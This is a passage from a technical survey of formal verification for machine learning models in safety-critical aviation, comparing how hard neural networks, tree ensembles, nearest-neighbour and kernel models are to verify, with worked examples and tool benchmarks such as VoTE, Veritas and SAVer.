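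The number of inputs matters as much for networks as for ensembles. A network can be verified by listing all its linear pieces, and with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units, the number of pieces grows at most like n^(h·d). In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that no method can do essentially better in the worst case, under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than "NP-complete problems have no fast method". An alert network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 5,051 pieces. For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the formula gives about 10⁵¹. They also prove that depth alone can make verification hard, even with a single input.

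Networks with smooth activation functions appear to be harder to verify than ReLU networks. Wurm (2026) reports in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that verifying networks with the common S-shaped activations or any non-linear polynomial activation is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. Researchers believe that problem is harder than anything in NP.

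### Kernel machines, nearest neighbours and recurrent networks

Researchers have studied the difficulty of verifying kernel machines much less thoroughly. With a quadratic kernel, the score is a quadratic function of the input, and Wurm notes that maximising even a convex quadratic over a region with flat sides is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). This is true even when the region is a box. If each node of a graph has an input between 0 and 1, the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all linked pairs is a convex quadratic. It is largest at a corner of the box, where it equals the number of links between nodes set to 0 and nodes set to 1. Maximising it therefore means finding the split that cuts the most links, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

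No comparable result seems to exist for the Gaussian kernel. A fast general method would be surprising, because sums of very wide Gaussians can approximate any quadratic.

A nearest-neighbour model stores labelled examples and gives a new input the majority label of the k closest ones. How hard it is to verify depends on how distance is measured. With ordinary Euclidean distance, "x is closer to this example than to that one" is a linear inequality, because the squares of x cancel. For k = 1, verification therefore takes one linear program per stored example. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any fixed k, checking whether some input within a given Euclidean distance of the original gets a different label can be done in polynomial time. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, the same problem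 is NP-complete.

A recurrent network feeds part of its output back in at the next step. For a fixed number of steps, an engineer can make one copy of the network per step and treat the chain as an ordinary network, so the ReLU results apply. Without a limit on the steps, no method can decide for every recurrent network whether it is correct. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate any computer program, and Urban and Miné note that, by Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, found few publications on verifying recurrent networks.

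### Changing the question changes the ranking

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer several questions about three families of models with yes-or-no inputs: decision diagrams (trees whose branches may rejoin), perceptrons (linear models with a cut-off) and ReLU networks. Networks were never easier than the other two, but neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons were easiest on every question.

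For yes-or-no inputs, local robustness can be measured by how few inputs must change to flip a decision. Checking whether a given number of changes is enough takes polynomial time for decision diagrams and perceptrons but is NP-complete for neural networks. For numerical inputs, the robustness of the linear alert score s = 0.4v − d can be calculated directly. At d = 1 and v = 8, the score is 2.2. If both inputs can shift by up to ε, the score can fall by at most 1.4ε, so it stays positive and the alert stays on for any ε below 1.57.

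The order of difficulty changes when the task is to find the smallest set of inputs that determines a decision regardless of the values of the other inputs. This is easy for perceptrons but NP-complete even for a single decision tree, although the tree's leaves are easy to list. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this kind of comparison to questions about a whole model.

Violations are easier to count for trees than for perceptrons or neural networks. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, use the term quantitative verification for finding the proportion of inputs that satisfy a property. For a tree, a program can add up the volumes of the leaves that violate the property. For a perceptron, exact counting is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, because it includes counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. Barceló, Monet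 and colleagues show that a fast method can still approximate the count for a perceptron to within any chosen percentage, but that no fast method can do this for neural networks under standard assumptions.

Developers who convert a trained model may want to check that the new version is equivalent, meaning that it computes the same function. Two linear models are equivalent if their coefficients match, and for two trees a program can compare every pair of overlapping leaves. For two ensembles or two ReLU networks, the check is whether the difference between their outputs is ever non-zero, which is again hard. Equivalence is unexpectedly easy to check for two Gaussian kernel machines with the same γ. Gaussians with different centres cannot cancel one another everywhere, so the machines have identical scores only if their support vectors and coefficients match. They could still make the same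 decisions with different scores, which is harder to check.

In the table, "easy" means polynomial time and "hard" means at least as hard as an NP-complete problem in the worst case.

| Model | Forbidden output in a box | Local robustness | Same function as another model | Counting violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard exactly, easy approximately |
| Single tree | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
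| Tree ensemble | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| ReLU network | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard, even approximately |
| Nearest neighbours (Euclidean, fixed k) | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Gaussian kernel machine | No known result | No known result | Easy for scores | No known result |

Other properties are also hard to verify. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether an ensemble's output can swing abruptly when one input changes slightly. For ReLU networks, Wurm shows that checking whether the score ever falls when an input rises is as hard as the box question. A backdoor is a fixed pattern that forces one output regardless of the rest of the input. Searching for one is harder still, because each candidate pattern needs its own proof over all inputs. If the weights are uncertain, for instance because memory faults may alter them, even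 a network with no activation functions becomes hard to verify. Rounded arithmetic on the target computer also changes the problem.

Model families that are easy to verify lose some of their advantage in a control loop, where each output affects the next input. Suppose the model steers the aircraft. Over ten steps, a ReLU network with 300 units becomes a chain with 3,000 units, and a tree with fifty leaves can pass through up to 50¹⁰ (about 10¹⁷) sequences of leaves, though the aircraft's motion rules out many of them. With no time limit, the loop is itself a kind of recurrent network, and no method can decide in every case whether it is safe.

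### What worst-case results do not show

NP-completeness concerns the hardest models in a family as they grow, so a particular model may still have a quick proof. For example, a network with ten units has at most 1,024 on-off patterns, and a laptop can check them all.

Larger networks can be manageable too, because many units never switch within the box. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, and a unit that stays on or stays off throughout the box does not count towards that limit. If only 20 units can switch, solving about a million linear programs is enough to decide whether the property holds, whatever the size of the rest of the network. Local robustness covers a small box, where fewer units can switch, so it is often easier to prove in practice than a property of the whole operational design domain, although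 both are hard in theory. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many units, and it proved several properties of the 300-unit networks.

Other model families show the same gap between theory and practice. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote that the ensembles produced by common training methods might be easy to analyse, and their exact solver had acceptable running times on all the common models they tried. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues' solvers took less than two minutes on the NP-complete nearest-neighbour problems with hundreds of inputs and thousands of stored examples. But an applicant can't use the theory to predict whether its own model will be quick to verify. Dolcetti and colleagues report verification runs that last from a few seconds to days, though these need repeating only when the model changes.

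Results for the easy families can mislead in the opposite direction, because they measure the work against the size of the model. An engineer can convert any tree ensemble into a single tree that computes exactly the same function and belongs to an easy family. The engineer replaces every leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, repeats this for each remaining tree, and stores the total at the final leaves. But a hundred trees with four leaves each could produce 4¹⁰⁰ leaves, about 10⁶⁰, before the engineer removes the unreachable ones. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) proves that its limit on the size of such a tree is tight for some ensembles, and that finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard.

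A fair comparison therefore uses models of equal accuracy. If a tree needs ten billion leaves to match the accuracy of a network with twenty units, the network may well be easier to verify, since it has only about a million activation patterns to check.

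## Decision trees and tree ensembles

A single decision tree is easy to verify because it divides the input space into boxes, each with one output. The regions are boxes because each test in a tree trained by standard software compares one input with one threshold, such as d ≤ 3, and so cuts the space parallel to an axis.

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how a program finds these boxes. The root's box is the whole input space. At the test d ≤ 3, the left branch keeps the part of its parent's box where d is at most 3, and the right branch keeps the rest. One pass down the tree gives every leaf its box. To check the alert requirement, the program lists every leaf whose box overlaps the rectangle and whose score is 0 or less. The faulty leaf between d = 1.03 and d = 1.07, which 861 grid tests missed, would appear in that list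 with the exact range of inputs it affects.

The boxes also make it possible to compute robustness exactly. The smallest change that moves an input into a leaf's box shifts each coordinate outside the box's range to the nearest edge and leaves the others unchanged. The input d = 1, v = 8 is 0.03 away from the faulty leaf's box in d and 0.93 away in v. If no other "no alert" leaf is closer, the alert stays on as long as the error in each input is smaller than 0.93.

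### Forests, boosting and the number of combinations

Single trees tend to overfit, meaning they follow their training data so closely that they do worse on new data. Two common remedies combine many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random part of the data, using random subsets of the inputs, and averages the outputs. Gradient boosting trains trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the outputs. Boosted trees are usually shallower than those in a random forest, with depths of about 2 to 10.

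The training methods differ, but the finished models have almost the same form. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, write both as

f(x) = p(t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t_B(x)),

where B is the number of trees. For a forest, p divides the sum by B. For a boosted classifier, p usually turns the sums into probabilities.

An ensemble of 25 trees of depth 10 can have up to 2²⁵⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 10⁷⁵. Most of these combinations are impossible because they require, for example, the same input to be both below 1 and above 3. Practical methods depend on finding such contradictions early.

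### Three trees for the alert

Suppose training has produced three trees for the alert model, and the score is their sum.

- Tree 1 gives +1 if d ≤ 3 and v > 5, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives −0.5 if v ≤ 8 and d > 1, and +0.5 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives −0.6 if d ≤ 1, and +0.6 otherwise.

The score must be positive for every d from 0 to 2 and every v from 6 to 10. A quick check adds the lowest value that each tree can give inside this rectangle, which gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The score is therefore at least −0.1, which doesn't prove that it is positive.

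The bound is too low because no input can reach both low leaves. Tree 2 gives −0.5 only when d is above 1, and tree 3 gives −0.6 only when d is at most 1. Inside the rectangle, an input can reach one leaf of tree 1, three of tree 2 and two of tree 3. Two of the six combinations are impossible. The other four give scores of 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 2.1, so the true minimum is 0.9 and the requirement holds.

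The same calculation over the whole input space describes the model completely:

| | d ≤ 1 | 1 < d ≤ 3 | d > 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v ≤ 5 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 5 < v ≤ 8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| v > 8 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The table shows behaviour that the requirement doesn't cover. When v is above 8, the model alerts at every distance, which could mean false alarms for distant objects. The score also rises as d increases past 1, although a closer object should be more alarming. A reviewer can notice and question both behaviours in a table with nine cells. With hundreds of trees, the table is far too large to read, so a program has to search it.

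### How VoTE searches an ensemble

Törnblom, of the aircraft maker Saab, and Nadjm-Tehrani, of Linköping University, built VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), one version of which dates from 2019.

1. Where the requirement is a limit on the output, VoTE first adds up each tree's lowest and highest leaf values. If this bound is good enough, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, VoTE starts with the whole input region and an output of zero.
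3. It follows the branches of the first tree and cuts the region at each test. At a leaf, it adds the leaf's value to the output and goes on to the next tree with the smaller region.
4. If a cut leaves an empty region, VoTE drops that path and every combination that would have continued from it.
5. After the last tree, VoTE applies p and passes the region and its output to a separate property checker. A violation ends the search, and the region serves as a counterexample. If there is no violation, VoTE goes back and tries the next combination.

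At each test, VoTE explores the smaller of the two parts first, because smaller parts tend to become empty sooner. On digit-recognition forests, this made VoTE about 8 to 11 times faster than always exploring the left branch first.

*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021), by the same two researchers, describes a version of VoTE that calculates new bounds after each tree. The property checker returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure", and VoTE splits only the unsure regions further. In the alert example, the first bound of −0.1 gives "unsure". Tree 1 doesn't cut the rectangle. Tree 2 cuts it into three pieces with lower bounds of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, so all three pass and VoTE never splits on tree 3. If it had started with tree 3, two pieces would have been enough. The order of the trees therefore affects the running time, but VoTE takes them in the order they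 appear in the model file.

The first of the 2019 case studies used a model that predicts from six inputs whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. For each of 3,000 test examples, VoTE checked whether changes of up to 0.05 in the normalised inputs could alter the decision. Checking the whole set took 1 second for 20 boosted trees of depth 5, 511 seconds for 25 boosted trees of depth 15, and 2,520 seconds for a forest of 25 trees of depth 20. The forest was 94.5 per cent accurate, compared with 96.0 per cent for the larger boosted model.

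The most accurate forest and the most accurate boosted model kept the correct decision throughout the tested neighbourhood for only about a third of the examples. Adding 750,000 noisy training examples raised that share by up to 10.5 percentage points, but it also made the trees fuller, and the largest forest then took almost 15 hours to verify. An applicant who retrains for robustness may therefore need to allow more time for verification.

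The second case study used images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. VoTE couldn't handle letting every pixel change by one grey level, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani let only a 5 × 5 window change at a time. VoTE then took between 82 and 1,551 seconds on ensembles of up to 300 boosted trees. They also tried to list every box over the full input space for trees of depth 10. VoTE finished with four trees, but they stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours. Trees trained on 784 inputs rarely test the same input, so there are few contradictions that VoTE can use to prune the search. For the boosted digit models, VoTE couldn't even prove that the output probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

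In their 2021 paper, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added a case with few inputs and large ensembles. They trained 45 boosted models, each with 200 trees of depth 10, to imitate the collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had verified. They replaced every training example that broke any of ten requirements. Checking a model against most requirements took about a second, but the slowest took over ten minutes. Seven of the 175 checks found violations, although the training data contained none and every model had more than 95 per cent accuracy.

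### Other ways to search

Kantchelian and colleagues used an exact solver that treats verification as a mixed-integer linear program. Each threshold comparison becomes a yes-or-no variable, and linear constraints make exactly one leaf per tree active and keep the comparisons consistent (if d ≤ 1 then d ≤ 3). The alert trees contain four comparisons, and the rectangle already fixes two, because d is always below 3 and v always above 5. A general-purpose optimiser then finds the lowest possible sum. Allowing the variables to take fractional values makes it much faster but gives a looser bound.

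Hongge Chen and colleagues turned the problem into a graph problem in 2019. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) explain the method and its limits in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*. Each leaf becomes a vertex, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a group overlap, they all share a common point. A possible combination of leaves is therefore a clique, a set of leaves all joined to one another, with one leaf from each tree.

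Chen and colleagues' program merges trees in small groups instead of listing all the cliques, and it keeps only the compatible sums, which tightens the bound. In the alert example, merging trees 2 and 3 gives a lowest sum of −0.1, compared with −1.1 from their separate minima. Adding tree 1's value of +1 gives 0.9, which completes the proof. Merging trees 1 and 2 first would leave the bound at −0.1. The program can't determine in advance which merge will help, and each round takes exponentially more computation than the one before, so it often stalls after a few rounds.

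Veritas, the tool from Devos and colleagues, searches the same graph one leaf at a time. For each partial combination of leaves, it adds the values chosen so far to the best value still possible in each remaining tree, then extends the combination with the best total. It can stop at any time and still give an upper and a lower bound on the ensemble's extreme output. Across 12,600 bound calculations on a digit-recognition model with 50 trees of depth 5, Veritas reached the clique method's bound sooner in 98 per cent of cases and more than 1,000 times faster in 59 per cent.

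Early results are useful for certification because an applicant rarely needs the exact minimum. Once the lower limit on the alert score rises above 0, the requirement holds and the search can end. On harder problems, Veritas may stop with a gap between its lower and upper limits. In tests with random constraints, 25 to 500 trees and 30 seconds per problem, it found the exact answer to three to five times as many problems as the clique method, but left many unsolved.

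Abstract interpretation, the technique behind avionics code analysers such as Astrée, replaces exact values with ranges that are guaranteed to contain them. The 2021 version of VoTE uses this technique, as does a rival tool, Silva. The two took similar times on the digit models, but for a forest of 75 trees of depth 5, Silva needed 51 gigabytes of memory and VoTE 68 megabytes.

In *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2022) translate a trained model into a conventional program, add code that represents the possible disturbances, and run an existing program analyser. An analyser that stores one range per variable does not record which branch produced a value, and this is how the useless −0.1 arises. They recover the lost precision with trace partitioning, which tracks the branches separately, as splitting the alert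 rectangle at d = 1 does. The disturbances can follow rules, such as "this input may fall by up to 1 if it lies between 0 and 10", so an engineer could describe a sensor's known errors more accurately than with a single distance ε.

### Proofs over the whole input domain

Most of this work proves local robustness around test points. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) instead checks engineering requirements over every input in the model's domain. The models use groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open bank, slope and shaking strength to predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. Kumar trained them on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake.

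One requirement was that the model must not predict sliding where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. Another was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. A third covered sites that were far from a bank and had weak shaking. Only four training sites met both conditions, so test data would have included very few such sites.

Kumar wrote 100 boosted trees as one nested if-then-else expression with 2,380 leaves. Z3, a solver that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be true, then searched for violations of four requirements. The unconstrained model was 82.5 per cent accurate but broke all four, and Z3 found each counterexample within a second. One counterexample was a site with groundwater at 5.001 metres.

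SHAP is a widely used method that divides a prediction among the inputs. At another counterexample to the groundwater rule, it ranked groundwater as the least important of the four inputs. The other inputs made the prediction look reasonable, and the ranking did not show that the model had broken a rule. An applicant who offers such explanations to meet EASA's explainability objectives would still need to check the requirements separately.

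The shaking requirement compares two inputs at once, and checking it directly took 480 seconds on a model trained to satisfy it. Kumar also checked the trees one by one in 0.6 seconds. If no tree's output ever falls as the shaking increases, their sum can't fall either. The tree-by-tree check can't show that an ensemble violates the requirement, because the ensemble may satisfy it even though some of its trees don't.

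*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, which depended largely on the dataset and grew exponentially with model size. Boosted ensembles again seemed easier to verify than forests, but they were less robust. Kumar cites work by Varshney and colleagues that combines integer programming with logical solving and handles ensembles of 800 trees. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) counts sensitive inputs instead of finding just one, which would help an engineer decide whether a fault affects a small or large part of the domain.

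The times below are for a whole test set unless the table says otherwise.

| Ensemble | Inputs | What the tool checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 boosted trees, depth 15 | 6 | Robustness, collision prediction | 511 s |
| Forest of 25 trees, depth 20 | 6 | Robustness, collision prediction | 2,520 s |
| The same forest type, noisy training data | 6 | Robustness, collision prediction | 53,387 s |
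| 200 boosted trees, depth 10 | 5 | Collision avoidance requirements | About 1 s per model for most |
| 100 boosted trees, depth 5 | 4 | Ground movement requirements, whole domain | Typically under 5 s each |
| 150 boosted trees, depth 10 | 784 | Robustness, digits | 6,795 s, with 68 images unsolved |

### Ensembles built to be checked

An applicant who hasn't trained the model yet can choose a form that avoids the explosion. The simplest is an ensemble of stumps, which are trees with a single test. Each stump depends on one input, so the ensemble is a sum of one function per input, g₁(d) + g₂(v) in the alert example. A program can find the lowest score in a rectangle by adding the lowest value of each function there. This takes one scan through the thresholds, however many stumps there are.

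The shortcut fails if the disturbance has a shared budget, such as a limit on the total error across all inputs. Verification then requires choosing which inputs to disturb within that limit, which is a form of the knapsack problem, and Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues note that most of the hardness results for ensembles also apply to stumps.

Stumps also can't represent interactions, such as an input that raises the score in one situation and lowers it in another. Kumar's results suggest how much accuracy this might lose. Explainable boosting machines are sums of functions of one input plus a chosen number of functions of two inputs. Kumar's four unconstrained versions, with between zero and ten two-input functions, were between 74.6 and 80.1 per cent accurate, and the most accurate had ten. The best boosted ensemble reached 84.2 per cent.

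Another option is to force the model to be monotone, meaning that its output can only rise, or only fall, as a given input increases. Common boosting software offers this as a setting. If the alert score could never rise with d or fall with v, a single evaluation at d = 2, v = 6 would be enough to check the requirement for an ensemble of any size, as it was for the linear score.

Monotonicity constraints reduced accuracy on the earthquake data. Constraining three of the four inputs cut the boosted model's accuracy to 69.3 per cent and fixed only its violation of the shaking requirement. A boosting machine with all four inputs constrained met three requirements at 67.2 per cent accuracy, compared with about 58 per cent for always predicting "no sliding". This constrained model narrowly failed the fourth requirement, with a predicted probability of 50.3 per cent at a groundwater depth of 5.003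 metres. A constraint fixes the direction of an input's effect but not the level of the prediction, so the engineer still has to check the level. None of Kumar's 33 models was both more than 80 per cent accurate and fully compliant. The loss of accuracy may be smaller where the inputs describe the situation more completely, since the unconstrained models may have used the four measurements as stand-ins for unmeasured soil conditions.

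Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues restrict the thresholds instead. In a "large-spread" ensemble, whenever two trees test the same input, their thresholds are more than 2k apart, where k is the largest disturbance considered. A disturbance can then push any one input across a threshold in at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore don't interfere, so a program can analyse each tree separately and combine the results in polynomial time. The alert trees are not large-spread, because trees 2 and 3 both have a threshold at d = 1.

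Ordinary forests almost never have this property, because their trees tend to use the same useful thresholds. The training program therefore starts with an ordinary forest, picks trees that overlap little, and randomly shifts thresholds apart until the condition holds. On binary digit recognition with 101 trees, verifying the resulting forest on the whole test set took 129 seconds. The verifier Silva took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and still left 190 images unsolved. Accuracy fell by at most 0.03 in most of the comparisons, but it fell from 0.98 to 0.88 on malware detection and from 0.94 to 0.85 on spam.

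Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to boosting in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* and lost much less accuracy. Accuracy didn't change when each input could vary independently by up to k, and it fell by at most 0.03 for the other kinds of disturbance they tested. They proved that verification remains NP-hard for those other kinds, though their program was still fast in practice. They think boosting probably makes up for the missing thresholds because each new tree learns to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

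Large spread helps with small disturbances but much less with requirements over a wide region. The alert rectangle is 2 units wide in d, so analysing the trees separately would require thresholds on d in different trees to be more than 2 apart. Since d runs from 0 to 10, at most five trees could then use the distance. An applicant could use a large-spread ensemble to show stability under sensor noise, but would need a general search or a monotone model for the alert requirement.

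### Copying a network into a tree

Some functions, especially those learned by trial and error, are easier to learn with a neural network than with a tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, a method that trains a network first and then a tree that imitates it. In each round, VIPER runs the current tree in the simulated environment, records the situations it reaches, and labels each with the action the network would have taken. It then fits a new tree to all the data so far, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose the most reward. After the last round, it keeps the best tree.

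The training examples need to come from running the tree rather than the network, because a slightly wrong tree drifts into situations that the network never meets. Bastani and colleagues applied the method to a network that plays the video game Pong. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report that a standard solver verified properties of the extracted tree within seconds, and that the tree was much easier to verify than the network.

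The proof covers only the tree, so the product has to run the tree, not the network. The network supplies labelled examples for training the tree, which may learn the network's faults as well as its skill. The tree may also need to be large to copy a good network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than those of an earlier method, don't give the best performance for their size. *MoËT* (2019) uses a mixture of trees instead of a single tree.

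### Do trees suit certification better?

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani argue that tree-based models may be more appropriate than neural networks when verifiability matters, because their simple structure is easy to analyse systematically. The evidence supports this for models with a handful of inputs. Engineers have checked ensembles of 100 to 200 trees against real requirements in seconds. Where a requirement failed, the tool returned an input that anyone can run through the model to confirm the failure. Proofs can also follow the model's arithmetic closely, because VoTE and Kumar's encoding use the same 32-bit numbers as the training software.

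Critics object first that trees are poorly suited to images. The best forest in the digit study recognised 96.4 per cent of the digits, whereas ordinary neural networks exceed 99 per cent, and centred grey digits are far easier to recognise than a runway in rain. A threshold on one pixel is of little use when the runway may appear anywhere in the frame. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also found a digit that their ensemble misread after an invisible change to one pixel. Their verification method also failed on images, so trees provide neither the accuracy nor the proof needed to certify a camera function.

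The second objection is that a tree's output jumps. With the three alert trees and v = 9, the score rises by 1.2 when d goes from 1.00 to 1.01. A jump in an alert score is harmless unless it crosses zero, and every classifier has a boundary where a tiny change flips the decision. If the output moves a control surface, however, each jump makes the surface move abruptly. Adding more trees can make the jumps smaller, but it also increases the number of boxes that a program has to search for abrupt changes.

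It is harder to establish whether a tree ensemble small enough to verify performs as well as a network small enough to verify. In 2019 Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found no established benchmark that compares model families on both accuracy and verifiability. Their collision avoidance ensembles gave the same advice as the original networks on more than 95 per cent of test inputs, so the advice could still have differed on one input in twenty-five. An applicant whose model takes a few measured inputs would have to train both kinds of model on the same data and time the proofs for each.

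## Support vector machines and other kernel models

Kernel models can give a smooth output, without the jumps of a tree ensemble, and with few inputs an engineer can sometimes check one by hand. The best known is the support vector machine, whose score is

s(x) = Σ cᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b.

Training looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. Most training examples have a coefficient cᵢ of zero and drop out of the sum, and the remaining examples are the support vectors. The developer also caps the size of every coefficient, which limits the influence of any one mislabelled example. The training problem is convex, meaning that any local optimum is also a global one, so training twice on the same data gives the same score. Deleting an example that is not a support vector does not change the score either. These properties make LM-11, EASA's objective on the stability of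 the learning algorithm, easier to meet than with a neural network.

The choice of kernel K largely determines what anyone can prove afterwards.

### Linear kernel: an exact answer in one step

With a linear kernel, K(xᵢ, x) is the dot product xᵢ · x, and the sum simplifies to s(x) = w · x + b, where w = Σ cᵢxᵢ. Suppose the alert model has two support vectors, (d, v) = (2, 6) with coefficient 2.5 and (2.8, 5.6) with coefficient −2.5, and b = −1. Then w = (−2, 1) and the score is s = v − 2d − 1.

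Over a box with centre m and half-widths rⱼ, the lowest score is

w · m + b − Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ.

Moving input j by at most rⱼ from the centre of a box can lower the score by at most |wⱼ|rⱼ, and all the inputs can take their worst values at once. The alert rectangle is centred at d = 1, v = 8, where the score is 5. Its half-widths are 1 in d and 2 in v, so the score can fall by at most 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The minimum is 1, at d = 2 and v = 6, so the requirement holds. If the minimum had been negative, the same corner would have been a counterexample.

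The engineer has to collapse the sum before computing any ranges, because the collapsed form contains each input once, whereas the original contains it once per support vector (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019, *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*). In the alert model, the first support vector's term lies between 90 and 160 over the rectangle, and the second subtracts between 84 and 154. Treating the two as independent gives a lowest score of 90 − 154 − 1 = −65, although the true minimum is 1.

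### Gaussian kernel: one bound per support vector

A sum of Gaussians does not simplify in this way. The most basic method bounds each term separately. A term with a positive coefficient is smallest at the point of the box farthest from its support vector, and a term with a negative coefficient is most negative at the nearest point.

In one example, γ = 0.1, the positive support vector is (1, 8) with coefficient 1, the negative one is (5, 3) with coefficient −1, and there is no bias. The rectangle's corners are its farthest points from (1, 8), at a squared distance of 5, so the first term is at least exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607. Its nearest point to (5, 3) is the corner (2, 6), at a squared distance of 18, so the second term subtracts at most exp(−1.8) ≈ 0.165. The score is therefore at least 0.441, and the requirement holds.

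This bound is exact here because both worst cases occur at the corner (2, 6). With more support vectors, the worst cases usually occur at different points. For example, two positive support vectors at (0, 8) and (2, 8) give a bound of 0.899, but the true minimum of their sum is 1.120, because an input far from one is close to the other. Cutting the rectangle in half at d = 1 raises the bound to 1.056.

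Support vectors with opposite signs loosen the bound more, and they often sit close together because they mark out the boundary between the classes. If a positive and a negative one both lie very near (1, 8), they nearly cancel for every input, but bounding them separately gives a lower bound of 0.607 − 1 = −0.393. A hundred such pairs would lower the bound by 39 and hardly change the score. With two inputs, the engineer can keep cutting the rectangle into smaller pieces until the bound is tight enough, but halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a small image would create 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

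Setting γ to 1 lowers the two-vector model's minimum score over the rectangle from 0.441 to 0.007, so a bias of −0.01 would violate the requirement. Far from every support vector, the Gaussian terms are close to zero, so the sign of b determines the model's output where it had no training data. For an alert, an engineer would probably want b to be positive.

### SAVer, the first verifier for these models

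Ranzato and Zanella knew of no earlier formal method for proving the robustness of support vector machines. Their prototype, SAVer, uses abstract interpretation with two ways of representing a set of inputs, one of which is an interval for each quantity. Intervals don't record when terms share an input, so if x lies between −1 and 1, the interval for x − x runs from −2 to 2.

The other is the reduced affine form, which writes each input x as its centre plus its half-width times its own symbol ε between −1 and 1, so x − x comes out as exactly 0. Additions and multiplications by constants stay exact, but squares and exponentials introduce errors, which the form collects in one extra term. Without that shared term, every support vector would add a new error symbol and the calculation would become too slow.

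Ranzato and Zanella demonstrate this on a model with a squared polynomial kernel and four support vectors, using a box that extends 1 either side of the point (5, 1) in each coordinate. One of the kernel values is (47 + 8ε₁ + 7ε₂)², where ε₁ and ε₂ range from −1 to 1. It expands to 2,209 + 752ε₁ + 658ε₂ + (8ε₁ + 7ε₂)². The affine form can store everything except the final squared term, which lies between 0 and 225, so SAVer replaces that term with 112.5 ± 112.5. After adding up the terms for all four support vectors, the affine form gives a score between 0.20 and 3.07, which proves that the decision never changes in the box. Intervals give a range of −9.2 to 12.7, which includes both signs and so can't rule out a change. In another of their examples, intervals gave the better lower limit, so SAVer computes both ranges and keeps the overlap.

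They tested SAVer on two sets of 10,000 small grey images, one of handwritten digits (MNIST) and one of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They left out the images that the models misclassified, about 3 per cent of the digits for the Gaussian kernel and 7 per cent for the linear one. For each remaining image, SAVer checked whether the decision stayed the same when every pixel could change independently by up to δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Gaussian kernel gave the highest share of proved images. Zanella (2019), in a short paper with the same title, lists the results for the digits:

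| Largest change in each pixel (δ) | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.83% |
| 0.03 | 99.19% |
| 0.05 | 93.58% |
| 0.07 | 67.76% |
| 0.10 | 16.38% |

Verifying each image took about 0.42 seconds, regardless of δ. Using intervals alone took a few milliseconds but proved much less. The time grows in proportion to the number of support vectors.

A second test let the pixels in a border around the image take any value. With a border two pixels wide, SAVer proved robustness for 99.64 per cent of the digits but only 4.71 per cent of the clothing images. Digits have blank edges, while clothes often reach the border.

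Ranzato and Zanella also found that models trained on more images were harder to prove robust, which they attributed to overfitting. But larger training sets also produce more support vectors, which loosen the bounds. Because SAVer is sound but incomplete, its results alone cannot show whether a proof failed because the model is fragile or because the bounds are loose.

The same doubt affects Ranzato and Zanella's comparison with DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks. On 100 digits with δ = 0.03, SAVer proved that every decision of the Gaussian model was robust. DeepPoly proved this for about 80 per cent of decisions by a network trained to resist such changes and about 10 per cent by an ordinary one, according to figures that Ranzato and Zanella read off published charts. Each result depends on both the model and the verifier.

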